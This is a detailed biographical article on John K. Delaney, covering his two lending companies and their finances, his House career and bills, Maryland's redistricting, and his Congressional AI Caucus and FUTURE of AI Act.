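# John K. Delaney: lender, congressman and presidential candidate

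## How did Delaney build two public lending companies?

John Kevin Delaney (born April 16, 1963) is an American businessman and Democratic politician who started two lending companies before he entered Congress. He co-founded HealthCare Financial Partners in 1993 and sold it in 1999, then co-founded CapitalSource in 2000 and left its board in December 2012. He represented Maryland's 6th district in the US House of Representatives from January 2013 to January 2019 and founded the Congressional Artificial Intelligence Caucus there. He announced a run for the 2020 Democratic presidential nomination in July 2017 and, according to CNN's *John Delaney Fast Facts* (2024), withdrew on January 31, 2020. In September 2021 he became executive chairman of Forbright Bank, whose parent company went public in June 2026.

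### An electrician's son

Delaney grew up in Wood-Ridge, New Jersey, where his father, Jack, was a union electrician and his mother, Elaine, was a homemaker. Neither had studied beyond high school. Delaney worked construction in the summers. According to the *Full Biography* from the Office of Congressman John Delaney, he attended Columbia University on scholarships from his father's union local, the American Legion, the Veterans of Foreign Wars and the Lions Club. His mother wanted him to be a doctor, but briefly working at St. Luke's Hospital in New York put him off medicine. He told Washingtonian in *John Delaney* (2012) that applying to law school was basically a way of telling his parents he wouldn't become a doctor.

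Delaney graduated from Columbia in 1985 and Georgetown University Law Center in 1988, according to Maryland Manual On-Line's *John K. Delaney*. The people he met at Georgetown seem to have mattered more than the law he studied. They included Ethan Leder and Edward Nordberg Jr., his future business partners, and April McClain, his future wife. A New York firm had already hired him, but McClain didn't want to live in New York, so he stayed in Washington and practiced briefly at Shaw Pittman.

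In 1990 Delaney and Leder founded or bought (accounts differ) American Home Therapies, which provided health care in patients' homes, including intravenous drugs. They later sold it to a subsidiary of the chemicals group W.R. Grace. *David takes aim at the Goliaths of health care*, a 1998 trade-press profile of Delaney, dates the sale to 1992. Leder later told Washingtonian that running the company had taught them about the field they were going to finance.

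### Lending against unpaid medical bills

A nursing home has to pay its nurses right away, but the insurer or government program that covers its patients may take two to four months to pay. The faster the business grows, the more of its money is tied up in payments it is still waiting for. The usual remedy is a bank loan, but Delaney thought large banks had made those nearly impossible for small operators to get. In the 1998 profile, he described the owner of ten nursing homes who asks a local lending office for a loan. The office refers the owner to the bank's health care specialist in Charlotte, who understands the business well but turns down the loan because it is below the bank's minimum of about $20 million.

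Delaney, Leder and Nordberg set up HealthCare Financial Partners in 1993 to make those loans. It was a commercial lender that aimed to lend to small and middle-market businesses. Middle-market companies are larger than small shops but smaller than the corporations that can easily sell bonds or shares. The company's *Form 10-K/A* (1998), an amended annual report, gives its lending range as $100,000 to $10 million per client.

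For smaller clients it bought unpaid bills in batches. Suppose the lender expects to collect $1 million on a nursing home's bills. That is less than their face value because insurers reject some claims and reduce others. The lender's auditors estimated the collectible amount from past payments and denials. After a 3 percent fee, the purchase price is $970,000. The lender pays the client 80 percent of that, or $776,000, immediately and holds back the other $194,000. (The company's actual fees ran from 1 to 5 percent and its advances from 65 to 85 percent.) The client keeps billing as usual, but the payments go to a lockbox, a collection account that the lender empties every day. Federal rules generally required Medicare and Medicaid to pay the provider directly, so the lockbox for those payments was in the client's name.

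If the full $1 million arrives, the lender releases the $194,000 holdback and keeps $30,000. That is a return of 3.9 percent over 90 days on the $776,000 it advanced, or nearly 16 percent a year. If the payers send less, the shortfall comes out of the holdback first. They could underpay by $224,000 before the lender lost any of its advance, and the lender could also draw on holdbacks from the client's other batches.

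Larger clients got revolving credit lines secured on the same kind of bills, at one to three percentage points above banks' prime rate plus fees. These credit lines became most of the business. In 1997 the company earned an overall yield of 16.8 percent and paid 8.6 percent on its own borrowings. Some of its clients had little capital, a short history or no profits, which helps explain what it charged. But the money to repay the loans came from the clients' payers, and Medicare and Medicaid owed about two thirds of the bills in the main program. The company had not lost money on any loan through the end of 1997.

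HealthCare Financial Partners grew quickly. Its *Form 10-K/A* (1999) reports that it had advanced $4.3 billion since 1993, more than half of it in 1998, and that its net income rose from $8.0 million in 1997 to $19.8 million in 1998. By then it had taken its first credit losses, which it called minor. Much of the money it lent was borrowed. At the end of 1997, bank lines and short-term notes covered about two thirds of what it had lent out.

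### What the first company's shareholders earned

HealthCare Financial Partners first sold shares to the public in its initial public offering (IPO) on November 21, 1996. The 1998 profile lists the price as $12.50 a share, while American Banker's *Heller Buying a Health-Care Finance Company for $483 Million* lists it as $10.

The $10 figure can't be right, because the company recorded $26.7 million from selling 2,415,000 shares, or $11.07 a share. At $12.50, fees and costs would have taken about 11 percent, which is plausible for such a small offering. The shares also never traded below $12.12 in their first weeks.

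A share split doesn't explain the lower price. The company split its stock 4.56 to 1 in September 1996, before the offering, and didn't split it again in the next few years. The 1997 prices in Heller Financial's *Proxy Statement/Prospectus* (1999) closely match those the company had published in early 1998, and a later split would have required them to be restated.

The stock closed as high as $61.31 in the second quarter of 1998. It had fallen to $28.50 by April 19, 1999, before Heller Financial, a much larger commercial lender in Chicago, agreed to pay $35 a share. Robert Napoli, an analyst at ABN Amro, told American Banker that the premium was "fair" and that the stock had risen too high in early 1998, when "it looked less like a finance company and more like an Internet company."

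Heller Financial's *Form 8-K* (1999) reports that the sale closed on July 28, 1999 for about $483 million in cash and shares. An investor who bought at $12.50 and held until the sale received no dividends but made 180 percent in two years and eight months, or about 47 percent a year. One who bought at the 1998 peak lost 43 percent. Delaney received $2.0 million for his canceled stock options, in addition to the proceeds from his shares, and took charge of Heller's health care lending.

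Delaney was 33 when his first company went public, and its shares traded on Nasdaq until the end of 1998, when he was 35. This contradicts the popular claim, made in Washingtonian, that at 32 he was the youngest chief executive of a company on the New York Stock Exchange. Both of his companies were eventually listed on that exchange.

### CapitalSource and its borrowed money

Delaney and Jason Fish, a former partner at the investment firm Farallon Capital Management, founded CapitalSource in 2000 with more than $500 million from investors. Farallon had been one of the two investors behind the partnership that held most of the early loans from Delaney's first company. *CapitalSource Inc*, an investor's write-up on Value Investors Club, reports that just before CapitalSource's IPO, Farallon owned 32 percent of the company and the private equity firm Madison Dearborn owned 18 percent. Thomas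 Steyer, who would later compete with Delaney for the 2020 presidential nomination, took one of Farallon's two seats on the board.

CapitalSource was meant to fill the same lending gap in a wider market. Delaney argued that since Russia's default in 1998, lenders had crowded into a few fashionable industries and left ordinary companies short of credit. GlobeSt reported that CapitalSource would lend $1 million to $40 million at a time to businesses with revenues of $20 million to $100 million, and that it would start as a generalist and later divide into specialist groups.

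CapitalSource went public in August 2003. Its prospectus (CapitalSource, 2003) offered shares at $14.50 each, for a total of $308.9 million. About $218 million went to the company, $72 million to existing shareholders and the rest to the underwriters. Three years later, CapitalSource's *Fact Sheet* (2006) reported $10.5 billion of loan commitments, 549 employees and a net income of $164 million for 2005.

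Banks make loans with their customers' deposits. CapitalSource had no depositors, so it borrowed from large banks, lent the money on, and then securitized the loans, pooling them and selling investors notes that the loans' repayments would cover. It used the proceeds to pay down its bank debt so that it could borrow and lend again. National Mortgage News' *CapitalSource Prices $782MM Deal* covered one of these securitizations in 2006, in which the safest notes paid only 0.12 of a percentage point more than the rate at which banks lent to each other. The method worked very well when the company could borrow that cheaply, but it had to find willing lenders every time a debt fell due, whatever the state of the markets.

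In 2006 CapitalSource also became a real estate investment trust (REIT), a type of US company that avoids most corporate tax if it holds mainly property assets and pays out at least 90 percent of its taxable income. The structure was an odd fit for a company that lent to retailers and manufacturers. CapitalSource bought health care buildings, mostly nursing homes, and leased them to operators, and it held a large portfolio of residential mortgage securities, probably in good part to keep its share of property assets high enough. The payout rule also left it with less retained profit to absorb later losses.

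### Buying a bank's deposits

When credit became scarce in 2007 and 2008, CapitalSource needed a steadier source of money, and it found one in the deposits of Fremont Investment & Loan, in Brea, California. Fremont had been a major lender of risky, subprime mortgages until regulators ordered it out of that business in 2007, but it still held $5.6 billion in deposits as of March 2008. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which guarantees bank deposits, allowed a new CapitalSource Bank to take over Fremont's deposits and its 22 branches. The branches reopened under the new name in July 2008, Heisel reported in *Fremont back as CapitalSource* for the Los Angeles Times.

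The FDIC's *Order Granting Deposit Insurance, Approving a Merger*, dated June 17, 2008, set strict terms. The bank had to start with at least $921 million of capital and keep its capital at 15 percent of its risk-weighted assets. For three years, it could not pay dividends without permission. CapitalSource could fill no more than a quarter of the bank's board seats, and its three largest investors had to promise not to try to control the bank. In return, the bank could buy up to $2.2 billion of loans from its parent in its first months. Savers' deposits then replaced money from banks and bond investors as the funding for those loans.

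Delaney and his co-chief executives explained the advantage in their letter to shareholders about 2009. CapitalSource had made about $1 billion of new loan commitments at the bank that year at an average yield of 7.85 percent, and by the end of the year its deposits cost 2.38 percent. At those rates, borrowers pay $7.85 million a year on $100 million of loans and savers receive $2.38 million, which leaves $5.47 million before credit losses and expenses. This calculation is slightly too simple, because the bank had to fund part of its lending with shareholders' capital and held some assets that earned less. Its actual margin in the last quarter of 2009 was 4.66 percent. Deposits had cost 3.45 percent a year earlier, and on $5.6 billion the difference is worth about $60 million a year.

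### The losses of 2009

The deposits could not save CapitalSource's older loans. Many of these dated from 2005 to 2007, often on commercial property, and the parent company still funded most of them with borrowed money. Six credit lines with $1.4 billion outstanding had large repayments due in 2009, and the company expected holders of another $180 million of its debt to ask for repayment in March.

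CapitalSource lost $104 million in the first quarter of 2009, after setting aside $155 million for bad loans. The new bank accounted for only $94,000 of the loss, according to American Banker's *Provision Sparks CapitalSource Loss*. RTTNews' *CapitalSource Slips To Loss In Q2 On Higher Provisions, Charge* reported a second-quarter loss of $246.6 million, with $169 million set aside for bad loans and a $137 million charge on deferred tax assets. These are future tax savings, which a company must write down if it doubts it will earn enough profit to use them. The loss for the half year was $350.9 million. The shares stood at $4.11, 72 percent below the IPO price, though shareholders had also collected dividends. Heavy credit charges continued, and the company ended 2009 with what its leaders called a "large consolidated loss."

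They cautiously accepted some blame, writing that being more conservative than most competitors "was not good enough" and that this had been a very costly lesson. They did not admit to lax standards, and still placed CapitalSource among the prudent lenders of its day. By the end of 2009, however, the company had reserved 6.6 percent of its commercial lending assets against losses. That is $6.6 million for every $100 million, more than the $5.47 million a year that a good new loan of $100 million would bring in. Delaney's first company had been entirely a specialist lender, and they also conceded in the letter that CapitalSource's specialist businesses, such as health care, had clearly done better than its generalist ones.

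According to the same letter, 19 of the 20 largest US financial institutions at the end of 2007 had failed, merged in a hurry or taken massive federal aid, while CapitalSource had come through with "no government handouts." If "handouts" means bailout money, nothing in the company's account of how it raised cash that year contradicts this. It sold buildings, issued $282 million of new debt and raised $83 million from new shares. But "no bailout" would have been fairer, because the whole recovery depended on deposits that carried a federal guarantee, and savers would hardly have accepted 2.38 percent from a year-old bank during a banking crisis without one.

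CapitalSource gave up its REIT status in 2009 and sold the mortgage securities that went with it. Over the next few years it deliberately shrank, from $15.8 billion of assets in early 2009 to $8.3 billion, according to American Banker's *CapitalSource Soldiers On with Slow Transformation*. For 2012 it reported net income of $491 million, or $2.13 a share. The recovery was real, but about 70 percent of that profit, or $1.49 a share, was a tax benefit from reversing write-downs of deferred tax assets, the kind of charge that had deepened the 2009 loss.

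### Criticism of his lending

Delaney's business record became a public issue when he ran for the House in 2012. State senator Rob Garagiola, his main opponent in the Democratic primary, wanted voters to reject him because of it, according to a Washington Post article that ABF Journal summarized that March. Washingtonian reported that Garagiola's side portrayed Delaney as an unscrupulous banker who "preyed on others," lent money to substandard nursing homes, and made foreclosures part of his business. They also called him an out-of-touch "1-percenter." Washingtonian put his fortune at around $200 million, nearly all of it from the two companies.

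Delaney responded mostly by addressing the politics. He told Washingtonian that the party establishment was trying to "position me as a Republican running in the Democratic primary," and said he believed that business creates jobs and government does not. In the statement announcing his candidacy, he had cited his career as a qualification: "I understand how to create jobs and the needs of small businesses." His congressional office later said that the Treasury Department had recognized CapitalSource for lending to disadvantaged communities.

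The companies' own documents support parts of the charge but leave the most serious part unresolved. Nursing homes and other long-term care providers were the largest group of borrowers at HealthCare Financial Partners, with 42 percent of its loans at the end of 1997, and CapitalSource later owned such homes. A lender's accounts can't establish whether the care in them was poor. The loans were expensive, with the bill-buying business yielding 26.9 percent in 1995. Still, the borrowers were companies with lawyers and accountants, which makes "preyed on" harder to prove than it would be against a payday lender. The foreclosure charge is less clear, because CapitalSource also lent to other finance companies and listed mortgage and consumer finance among its fields, so some of its money probably reached households indirectly.

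Garagiola's campaign also attacked Delaney over a tax audit. The Internal Revenue Service was examining CapitalSource's returns for 2006 to 2008, the REIT years, and Garagiola's campaign said that both the business and Delaney's campaign were based on fraud. Delaney's campaign manager, Justin Schall, called this a lie and the audit "fairly standard," and pointed out that the company had disclosed it regularly since 2009, as the Associated Press' *IRS Audit Is Standard, Delaney's Camp Says* (2012) reported. The audit was not a finding of fraud, but the company had told investors that its senior managers had limited experience with the REIT rules and that it could not assure them it had met the requirements.

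### Leaving the company

Delaney left CapitalSource in stages. He was chief executive until the end of 2009, when Steven Museles and James Pieczynski took over as co-chief executives and he became executive chairman. The Washington Post, as relayed by ABF Journal (2012), attributed the change partly to his interest in public service. He took unpaid leave from January 4, 2012 to campaign. After winning the April primary, he resigned as executive chairman but remained chairman of the board (Equipment Finance Advisor, *John Delaney Resigns as CapitalSource Executive Chairman*, 2012). He left the board on December 20, 2012, two weeks before he took his seat in the House. The other directors made him chairman emeritus, an honorary title (Equipment Finance Advisor, *Delaney Steps Down As CapitalSource Board Chairman*, 2012). In 2014 CapitalSource merged into PacWest Bancorp, another California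 banking company.

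## What did he do in Congress?

Delaney served three terms in the House. Democrats were in the minority the whole time, so his bills had little chance of a vote unless Republican leaders agreed. He worked mostly on infrastructure, election rules and, later, artificial intelligence. He was good at finding Republican cosponsors, but his two best-known bills outside technology died in committee.

### How Maryland redrew the 6th district

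States redraw their congressional districts after each census so that the districts have equal populations. This is called redistricting, or gerrymandering when mapmakers do it to favor a party. In 2011 Democrats held Maryland's governorship, its legislature and six of its eight House seats. Roscoe Bartlett, a Republican in his tenth term, held one of the other two, the 6th district in the west and north of the state.

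John McCain had beaten Barack Obama in the old district by 58 percent to 40 in 2008, according to figures from the Rose Institute, a research center in California. The district had only 17,249 people too many, so removing a small area would have been enough. Instead, the state moved Republican areas into neighboring districts and added part of Montgomery County, in the heavily Democratic suburbs of Washington. Obama would have won about 56 percent of the 2008 vote in the new district, 16 points more than in the old one.

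Michael Busch, the Democratic speaker of Maryland's House of Delegates, told The Washington Times (2011) that the map largely followed residents' wishes, because many people in western Maryland worked in Montgomery County or used to live there. But Governor Martin O'Malley later testified that he had wanted a district whose voters "would be more likely to elect a Democrat than a Republican."

Republicans collected enough signatures to force a referendum on the map in November 2012, but 64 percent of voters approved it, according to the AFRO, a Baltimore newspaper. Michael Hough, a Republican delegate who had worked on the referendum, said that many people didn't know about the map.

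A lawsuit from 2013 came closer to overturning the district's map. In *Benisek v. Lamone* (2018), the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland ruled that the state had violated the First Amendment by disadvantaging the district's Republicans because of how they had voted. It ordered a new map for 2020. But on June 27, 2019, the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 in this case and one from North Carolina that federal courts should stay out of disputes over partisan gerrymandering. The justices did not find that the map was fair. Amy Howe of SCOTUSblog wrote that the majority thought the practice might be distasteful but left it to politicians to solve. By then Delaney had run in the district three times and left Congress.

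### Winning the seat in 2012

The map helped Democrats, but it doesn't seem to have been meant for Delaney. It brought the home of Rob Garagiola, the state senator whom many expected to challenge Bartlett, into the district but left Delaney's house in Potomac just outside. O'Malley testified that Delaney was "irate" and convinced that the mapmakers had excluded his house on purpose, the AFRO reported. Living outside the district was awkward but legal, because House members only have to live in the state they represent.

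Delaney won the five-way Democratic primary on April 3, 2012, despite the attacks on his lending business, taking 54 percent of the vote to Garagiola's 29. He had endorsements from Bill Clinton and The Washington Post. According to the Center for Public Integrity, he raised $4.43 million for the 2012 race, more than for either of his later House campaigns.

In the general election, Bartlett complained that Delaney didn't live in the district and "doesn't even vote frequently." Delaney's campaign answered that he lived 300 yards from the boundary and had missed two elections in ten years, according to an NPR report carried by WBOI (2012).

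Delaney beat Bartlett by 58.8 percent to 37.9, a margin of 64,608 votes, according to the Maryland State Board of Elections' *2012 Presidential General Election Results* (2012). The district's part of Montgomery County cast just under half the vote and went for Delaney by 69 percent to 29, a lead of roughly 60,000 votes. The two men were nearly level in the rest of the district, so Montgomery supplied almost his entire margin.

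### The close call in 2014

Two years later Delaney nearly lost to Dan Bongino, a Republican who had run for the Senate in 2012. Delaney won by 2,774 votes, or 49.7 percent to 48.2, according to the Maryland State Board of Elections' *Official 2014 Gubernatorial General Election results for Representative in Congress* (2014). Some accounts give a margin of about 2,200 votes, which was an early count. The official returns also show that Delaney carried two counties, though some accounts say he carried only Montgomery.

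| County (or part in the district) | Delaney | Bongino | Delaney's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montgomery | 53,480 | 32,089 | +21,391 |
| Frederick | 18,047 | 16,235 | +1,812 |
| Garrett | 2,196 | 6,751 | −4,555 |
| Allegany | 7,152 | 12,716 | −5,564 |
| Washington | 13,829 | 24,139 | −10,310 |
| Whole district | 94,704 | 91,930 | +2,774 |

Outside Montgomery, Delaney lost by 18,617 votes. Much of the change came from lower turnout. Turnout always drops when there is no presidential race, but it fell by more than 40 percent in Montgomery and by about a third elsewhere. Delaney's share in Montgomery also slipped, from 69 percent to 61. Republicans did well across Maryland that year, and their candidate Larry Hogan won the governorship on the same day.

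The new district boundaries made the seat winnable for a Democrat, but not safe. Delaney called it "a distinctly purple district" that forced him to speak to all his constituents. In 2016, with a presidential race on the ballot again, he beat Republican Amie Hoeber 56 percent to 40.

### Committee work

Delaney sat on the House Financial Services Committee for all six years, including its subcommittee on banks and consumer credit, so he helped oversee the industry he came from. Maryland Manual On-Line also lists him on the Joint Economic Committee from 2014 and on the Steering and Policy Committee, which assigns Democrats to committees, from 2017. In 2017 he became co-chair of an infrastructure task force for the New Democrat Coalition, a group of centrist House Democrats.

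Some of his work was local. In April 2017 he filed a bill to extend Garrett County's status under HUBZone, a program that gives small firms in struggling areas an advantage in winning federal contracts. The county had voted against him three to one in 2014. The House also passed two of his defense amendments in July 2017, according to Vote Smart's list of his public statements.

### Paying for infrastructure with overseas profits

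Delaney's main bill in his first term was the Partnership to Build America Act, which he introduced in May 2013. He meant it to solve two problems together. States and cities needed money for roads, water systems and schools, and American companies were keeping huge profits abroad. At the time, companies owed up to 35 percent federal tax on foreign profits, but generally only when they brought the money home.

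The bill would have created an American Infrastructure Fund and raised $50 billion for it by selling bonds to companies. The bonds were deliberately a poor investment, but for each dollar a company spent on them, it could have brought home several dollars of foreign profit tax-free. An auction would have set the exact number. *Delaney, Yoho, Davis to Introduce Bipartisan Bills Using International Tax Reform*, a press release about the 2017 version, uses four dollars as an example.

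If a company bought $100 million of the bonds, it could bring home $400 million, on which the tax could have been as much as $140 million. If it then sold the bonds for only $40 million, it would lose $60 million, the equivalent of a 15 percent tax on the $400 million. It would still come out as much as $80 million ahead.

The fund would then have lent to state and local governments or guaranteed their bonds. Delaney's office said this would finance $750 billion of investment, or $15 for every dollar raised. The fund would have been highly leveraged, starting with less than 7 percent of what it financed, whereas regulators had required CapitalSource's new bank to maintain a 15 percent capital ratio. But states default far less often than the businesses CapitalSource lent to.

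In *The Partnership to Build America Act*, Delaney (2013) advertised "zero federal appropriations," which is true but leaves out any lost tax. At the four-to-one ratio, companies that lent $50 billion would have brought home $200 billion, on which the full tax could have reached $70 billion. The government would have given up that $70 billion to borrow $50 billion if the companies would otherwise have paid the tax, but nothing if they would have left the money abroad forever.

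Michelle Surka, an advocate at the consumer group U.S. PIRG, said in a statement published by Common Dreams (2017) that Delaney's bills "strike a bad deal for little return" and reward companies for "tax gimmicks." She had a point about incentives, because a company that expects Congress to keep offering tax discounts has a reason to keep its profits abroad and wait.

Her criticism also covered the Infrastructure 2.0 Act, a companion bill that Delaney had added by 2015. It would have taxed existing overseas profits at 8.75 percent whether or not companies brought them home. Delaney's office said this would provide an extra $120 billion for the Highway Trust Fund, the main federal account for roads, enough to keep it solvent for six years. It was sounder tax policy than the other bill because companies couldn't avoid the tax by waiting, but it still gave them a large discount on the normal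 rate.

ProPublica's *H.R.2084* lists 75 cosponsors for the original bill, 39 of them Republicans, though Delaney's office later said there were more than 40 from each party. Senators Michael Bennet, a Colorado Democrat, and Roy Blunt, a Missouri Republican, introduced a version in January 2014. Despite this support, the bill did not get out of committee. Delaney reintroduced it in 2015 with 41 cosponsors, and again in 2017 with the Illinois Republican Rodney Davis.

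The Republican tax law of December 2017 eliminated the pool of untaxed overseas profits that both bills depended on. It imposed a one-time tax of 15.5 percent on profits held in cash and 8 percent on the rest, and did not set the revenue aside for infrastructure. At those rates, $200 billion in profits would yield between $16 billion and $31 billion, so Delaney's tax break probably would have cost the government some money, but much less than $70 billion.

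### A bill against gerrymandering

Delaney also tried to ban the kind of district map that had helped elect him. His Open Our Democracy Act of 2017 would have required independent commissions to draw House districts in every state. It would also have made Election Day a federal holiday and replaced party primaries with a single primary open to all candidates and voters. The top two candidates would have advanced to the general election.

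He had been promoting versions of this since 2014, when Lazarick (2014), in Maryland Reporter, called him the Maryland congressman who had "probably benefited most" from the 2012 gerrymander. Townhall (2019), a conservative outlet, later raised the question of hypocrisy. Delaney answered in a CNBC interview that he had become sensitive to the issue during his first campaign because voters in both parties were upset about it.

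The charge of hypocrisy is weak, because Delaney hadn't drawn the map and his bill could have lost him his own seat. But he risked little by proposing it, since it had almost no chance of passing, and he admitted he thought it was "pretty good politics." In a 2017 video explaining gerrymandering, he used a Republican map in Wisconsin as his example, according to IVN's *Only 15% of Congressional Elections are Competitive in 2018* (2017).

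There was good reason to seek a national law, because it would bind both parties at once. A party that gives up its gerrymander in one state loses seats, while its opponents keep their gerrymanders elsewhere.

The top-two primary is harder to defend. Delaney said that it had raised turnout in California and made the legislature there "more constructive," and that there was "zero cost to experiment." Tanzi Strafford, a local Republican official, replied that a study by the Public Policy Institute of California had found neither higher turnout nor more moderate candidates. Strafford also feared that two Democrats would often take both places on Maryland's November ballot, which would leave Republicans without a candidate of their own.

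The bill attracted less support than his infrastructure plan did. The 2015 version had four cosponsors, all Democrats, and died in a subcommittee, according to LegiScan's *Bill Sponsors*. The 2017 version didn't become law either.

### Paying for results

Delaney had more success with social impact partnerships, in which private investors pay for a social program, such as job training, and the government repays them only if the program meets agreed targets. In 2014 he and Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, introduced a bill to support these partnerships. Congress enacted a later version in February 2018 as part of a budget law, with $100 million in funding. Young was the lead sponsor and had moved to the Senate by then, so Delaney deserves credit more as an early partner than as the law's author.

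### How bipartisan was he?

The Lugar Center, a nonprofit founded by former Republican senator Richard Lugar, and Georgetown University jointly rank members of Congress. Half of a member's score depends on how often their own bills attract cosponsors from the other party, and half on how often they cosponsor the other party's bills. A score of zero is the average from 1993 to 2012 for members in the same position, majority or minority.

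Delaney ranked 53rd in the House for 2015–2016. For 2017–2018 he ranked 36th of 436 with a score of 1.093, according to The Lugar Center (2019), which considers scores above 1 outstanding. His score was the highest among the nine Democratic presidential candidates it had rated.

GovTrack, a website that follows legislation, ranked him third for bipartisanship among House Democrats in 2015. The two rankings use similar data, so they aren't really independent confirmation of each other. GovTrack's *2018 Report Cards* (2019) count the bills a member writes that have a cosponsor from the other party, and measure the share of the bills a member cosponsors that came from the other party.

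Neither of these measures covers how members vote. Axios (2019), citing FiveThirtyEight, reported that Delaney voted with President Trump's position 34.4 percent of the time. This doesn't contradict his high ranking. The Lugar Center's *The Bipartisan Index* explains that "bipartisanship is not centrism," and that its score leaves out votes, civility and cooperation in committees. It defends the focus on cosponsorship by arguing that members choose their bills carefully, while procedure often affects their votes.

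That is a fair argument, but a cosponsor only has to sign. Delaney's infrastructure bill did very well by this standard in 2013, but its 39 Republican cosponsors couldn't or wouldn't get their party's leaders to bring it to a vote. The rankings are good evidence that he sought and found Republican partners, but they show little about what he got done.

### Leaving the House

Delaney was already running for president and chose not to seek a fourth term in 2018. Despite rumors that he would challenge Hogan for governor, he did not enter that race either. David Trone, another wealthy Democratic businessman, won the 6th district that November and took office on January 3, 2019.

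## How did technology policy become one of his themes?

Artificial intelligence was an unusual cause for a member of Congress in 2015, and Delaney had made his money in lending, not technology. In *Facts Favor the Optimist*, an early 2023 interview on the podcast Tech'ed Up, he recalled that he had struggled to recruit colleagues for his Congressional Artificial Intelligence Caucus (AI Caucus) and that using the word "intelligence" alongside "House of Representatives" had drawn jokes.

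### The AI Caucus

A congressional caucus is a voluntary group of members with a shared interest. It can organize briefings and draw attention to a subject, but it can't pass or block bills. Delaney founded the AI Caucus in 2015, according to the Congressional AI Caucus' *Delaney Launches Bipartisan Artificial Intelligence (AI) Caucus for 115th Congress*. He relaunched it on May 24, 2017 with Pete Olson, a Texas Republican, as co-chair. Sources give two founding dates, probably because House caucuses have to register again for each new two-year Congress.

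Five other members, all Democrats, had joined by then: Jared Polis, Derek Kilmer, Anna Eshoo, André Carson and Debbie Dingell. So at first the caucus was bipartisan only because of Olson.

The Congressional AI Caucus had no clear legislative agenda, which is rare for a caucus, according to Nextgov's *Congressional AI Caucus Wants to Separate Fact From Fiction*. David Kenny, who ran IBM's Watson AI business, attended its first briefing in June 2017. The Hill's *Lawmakers prepare for forthcoming effects of AI on the economy* reported that Delaney spoke to the press that day alongside Kenny and Dean Garfield, the head of a technology trade group.

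Kenny knew the subject well but was not neutral. He had recently written to Congress to oppose both a tax on automation and a universal basic income (a regular payment to every citizen), calling such ideas "short term cop-outs." He wanted schools to teach more of the skills employers needed. Delaney was more open to a tax. He told reporters that if the government had to manage a lot of disruption, it would need to find the money somewhere. He thought it might be more realistic in the short term to subsidize wages in jobs that society needs but the market pays badly.

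The AI caucus's motto was "Educate then Legislate," according to the Office of Rep. Pete Olson's *Olson Thanks Delaney For His Leadership*. Delaney explained why education came first in his 2017 op-ed for The Hill, *Time to get smart on artificial intelligence*. He thought Congress knew so little about AI that its laws might be "at best irrelevant or at worst extreme." He also expected AI to affect the work of many committees, so he thought members needed a place to consider it as a whole. Olson told NPR (2017) that people of his generation heard "AI" and thought of *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

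In the 2023 podcast, Delaney said the need for such a group had become "really clear" when Facebook testified and senators didn't know what to ask. If he meant Mark Zuckerberg's testimony in April 2018, it came almost a year after the relaunch, so it can't have been why he started the caucus, though it may have confirmed his view.

### The FUTURE of AI Act

Delaney introduced his main AI bill, the Fundamentally Understanding The Usability and Realistic Evolution of Artificial Intelligence Act, or FUTURE of AI Act, on December 12, 2017. It would have required the Commerce Secretary to set up an advisory committee to study AI and recommend what the government should do, but it would not have regulated the technology itself.

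The bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Fundamentally Understanding The Usability and Realistic Evolution of Artificial Intelligence Act* (2017), would have given private industry and civil society six members each on a committee of 19 voting members, universities and other researchers five, and labor organizations two. At least one industry member had to come from a small business, and at least two civil society members from civil rights or civil liberties groups. Eight federal bodies, including the Labor Department and the Federal Trade Commission, would have had nonvoting seats.

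The committee's questions were mostly about the economy and the law:

- whether AI would destroy or create jobs, and whether AI itself could help retrain workers quickly
- how bias gets into AI systems through their training data, the people who build them and the places where they are used
- how AI would affect privacy, and whether it was outpacing consumer protection law
- who is responsible when an AI system breaks the law
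- how AI could help rural communities

It would have had 540 days to report to Congress and the Commerce Secretary, who would then have had 90 days to add recommendations.

The bill set no budget. The committee would have drawn on the Commerce Department's funds and could have raised up to half of its spending from private donors. The bill did not bar AI companies from donating, so they could have helped pay for the advice the government received about them. That was a weakness in a bill that otherwise limited industry's influence by keeping it below a third of the votes.

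The bill was also narrower than the idea Delaney had described to NPR two months earlier. He had wanted the Treasury to report on how AI would affect financial markets, the Defense Department on weapons, and the Labor Department on employment. The bill guaranteed neither the Treasury nor the Defense Department a seat on the committee, and its list of questions left out weapons and financial markets, though the committee could have added subjects.

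### What became of the bill

Democratic senators Maria Cantwell of Washington and Ed Markey of Massachusetts introduced a companion bill on the same day with Republican senator Todd Young, Delaney's partner on social impact partnerships. *Cantwell, Bipartisan Colleagues Introduce Bill* (2017), the announcement from Cantwell's office, quotes Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, who called the bill "very thoughtful and timely."

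Neither version got far. Delaney's bill went to six House committees, which supported his point that AI didn't belong to any one of them. It attracted eight cosponsors, six Democrats and two Republicans, according to ProPublica's *FUTURE of Artificial Intelligence Act of 2017*. Its last recorded action was its referral to a subcommittee on research and technology on May 22, 2018. ProPublica lists no action on the Senate bill after the day it was introduced.

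Congress later created a similar committee through the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which it passed as part of a defense law. The act required the Commerce Secretary to appoint a National AI Advisory Committee with members from universities, companies and civil society. Unlike Delaney's committee, it was set up mainly to advise the president and the office coordinating federal AI programs.

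His bill is similar enough to the law that it may have had some influence, but the similarity isn't evidence that he deserves credit. He had left Congress two years before the law took effect. The Senate AI Caucus' *Artificial Intelligence Caucus* traces these parts of the defense law to two other bills, the Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act and the National AI Research Resource Task Force Act.

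### Why he was optimistic about jobs

Delaney argued for AI by comparing it to the internal combustion engine and the semiconductor. In a 2017 op-ed, he asked readers to imagine that earlier generations had tried to hold back the telephone or the personal computer. He told NPR that innovation "has always created more jobs than it's taken away."

But Delaney didn't think everyone would benefit from AI. He usually compared it to globalization, which he thought was good for the country as a whole but hurt many people, as the government should have foreseen. He called the lack of help for them a "failure of public policy" and wanted to avoid repeating it with AI. The op-ed mentioned benefits that workers could take from job to job, a stronger safety net, and more spending on research and infrastructure.

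He also worried that the United States would fall behind other countries. In Bloomberg Law's *Tech on the Hill with Rep. John Delaney*, a 2018 interview, he said that Japan, China and Canada had national AI strategies while the United States had none, which "struck me as a huge problem." He thought the country was starting "a little late" but that its strong companies would help it catch up.

In early 2018, Delaney told Axios, in *The AI-optimist for president*, that Amazon and a few other companies could afford long-term research because their shareholders were willing to wait for profits. But he argued that relying on them had a drawback, because if the government also cut basic research, the most important inventions would come only from those companies.

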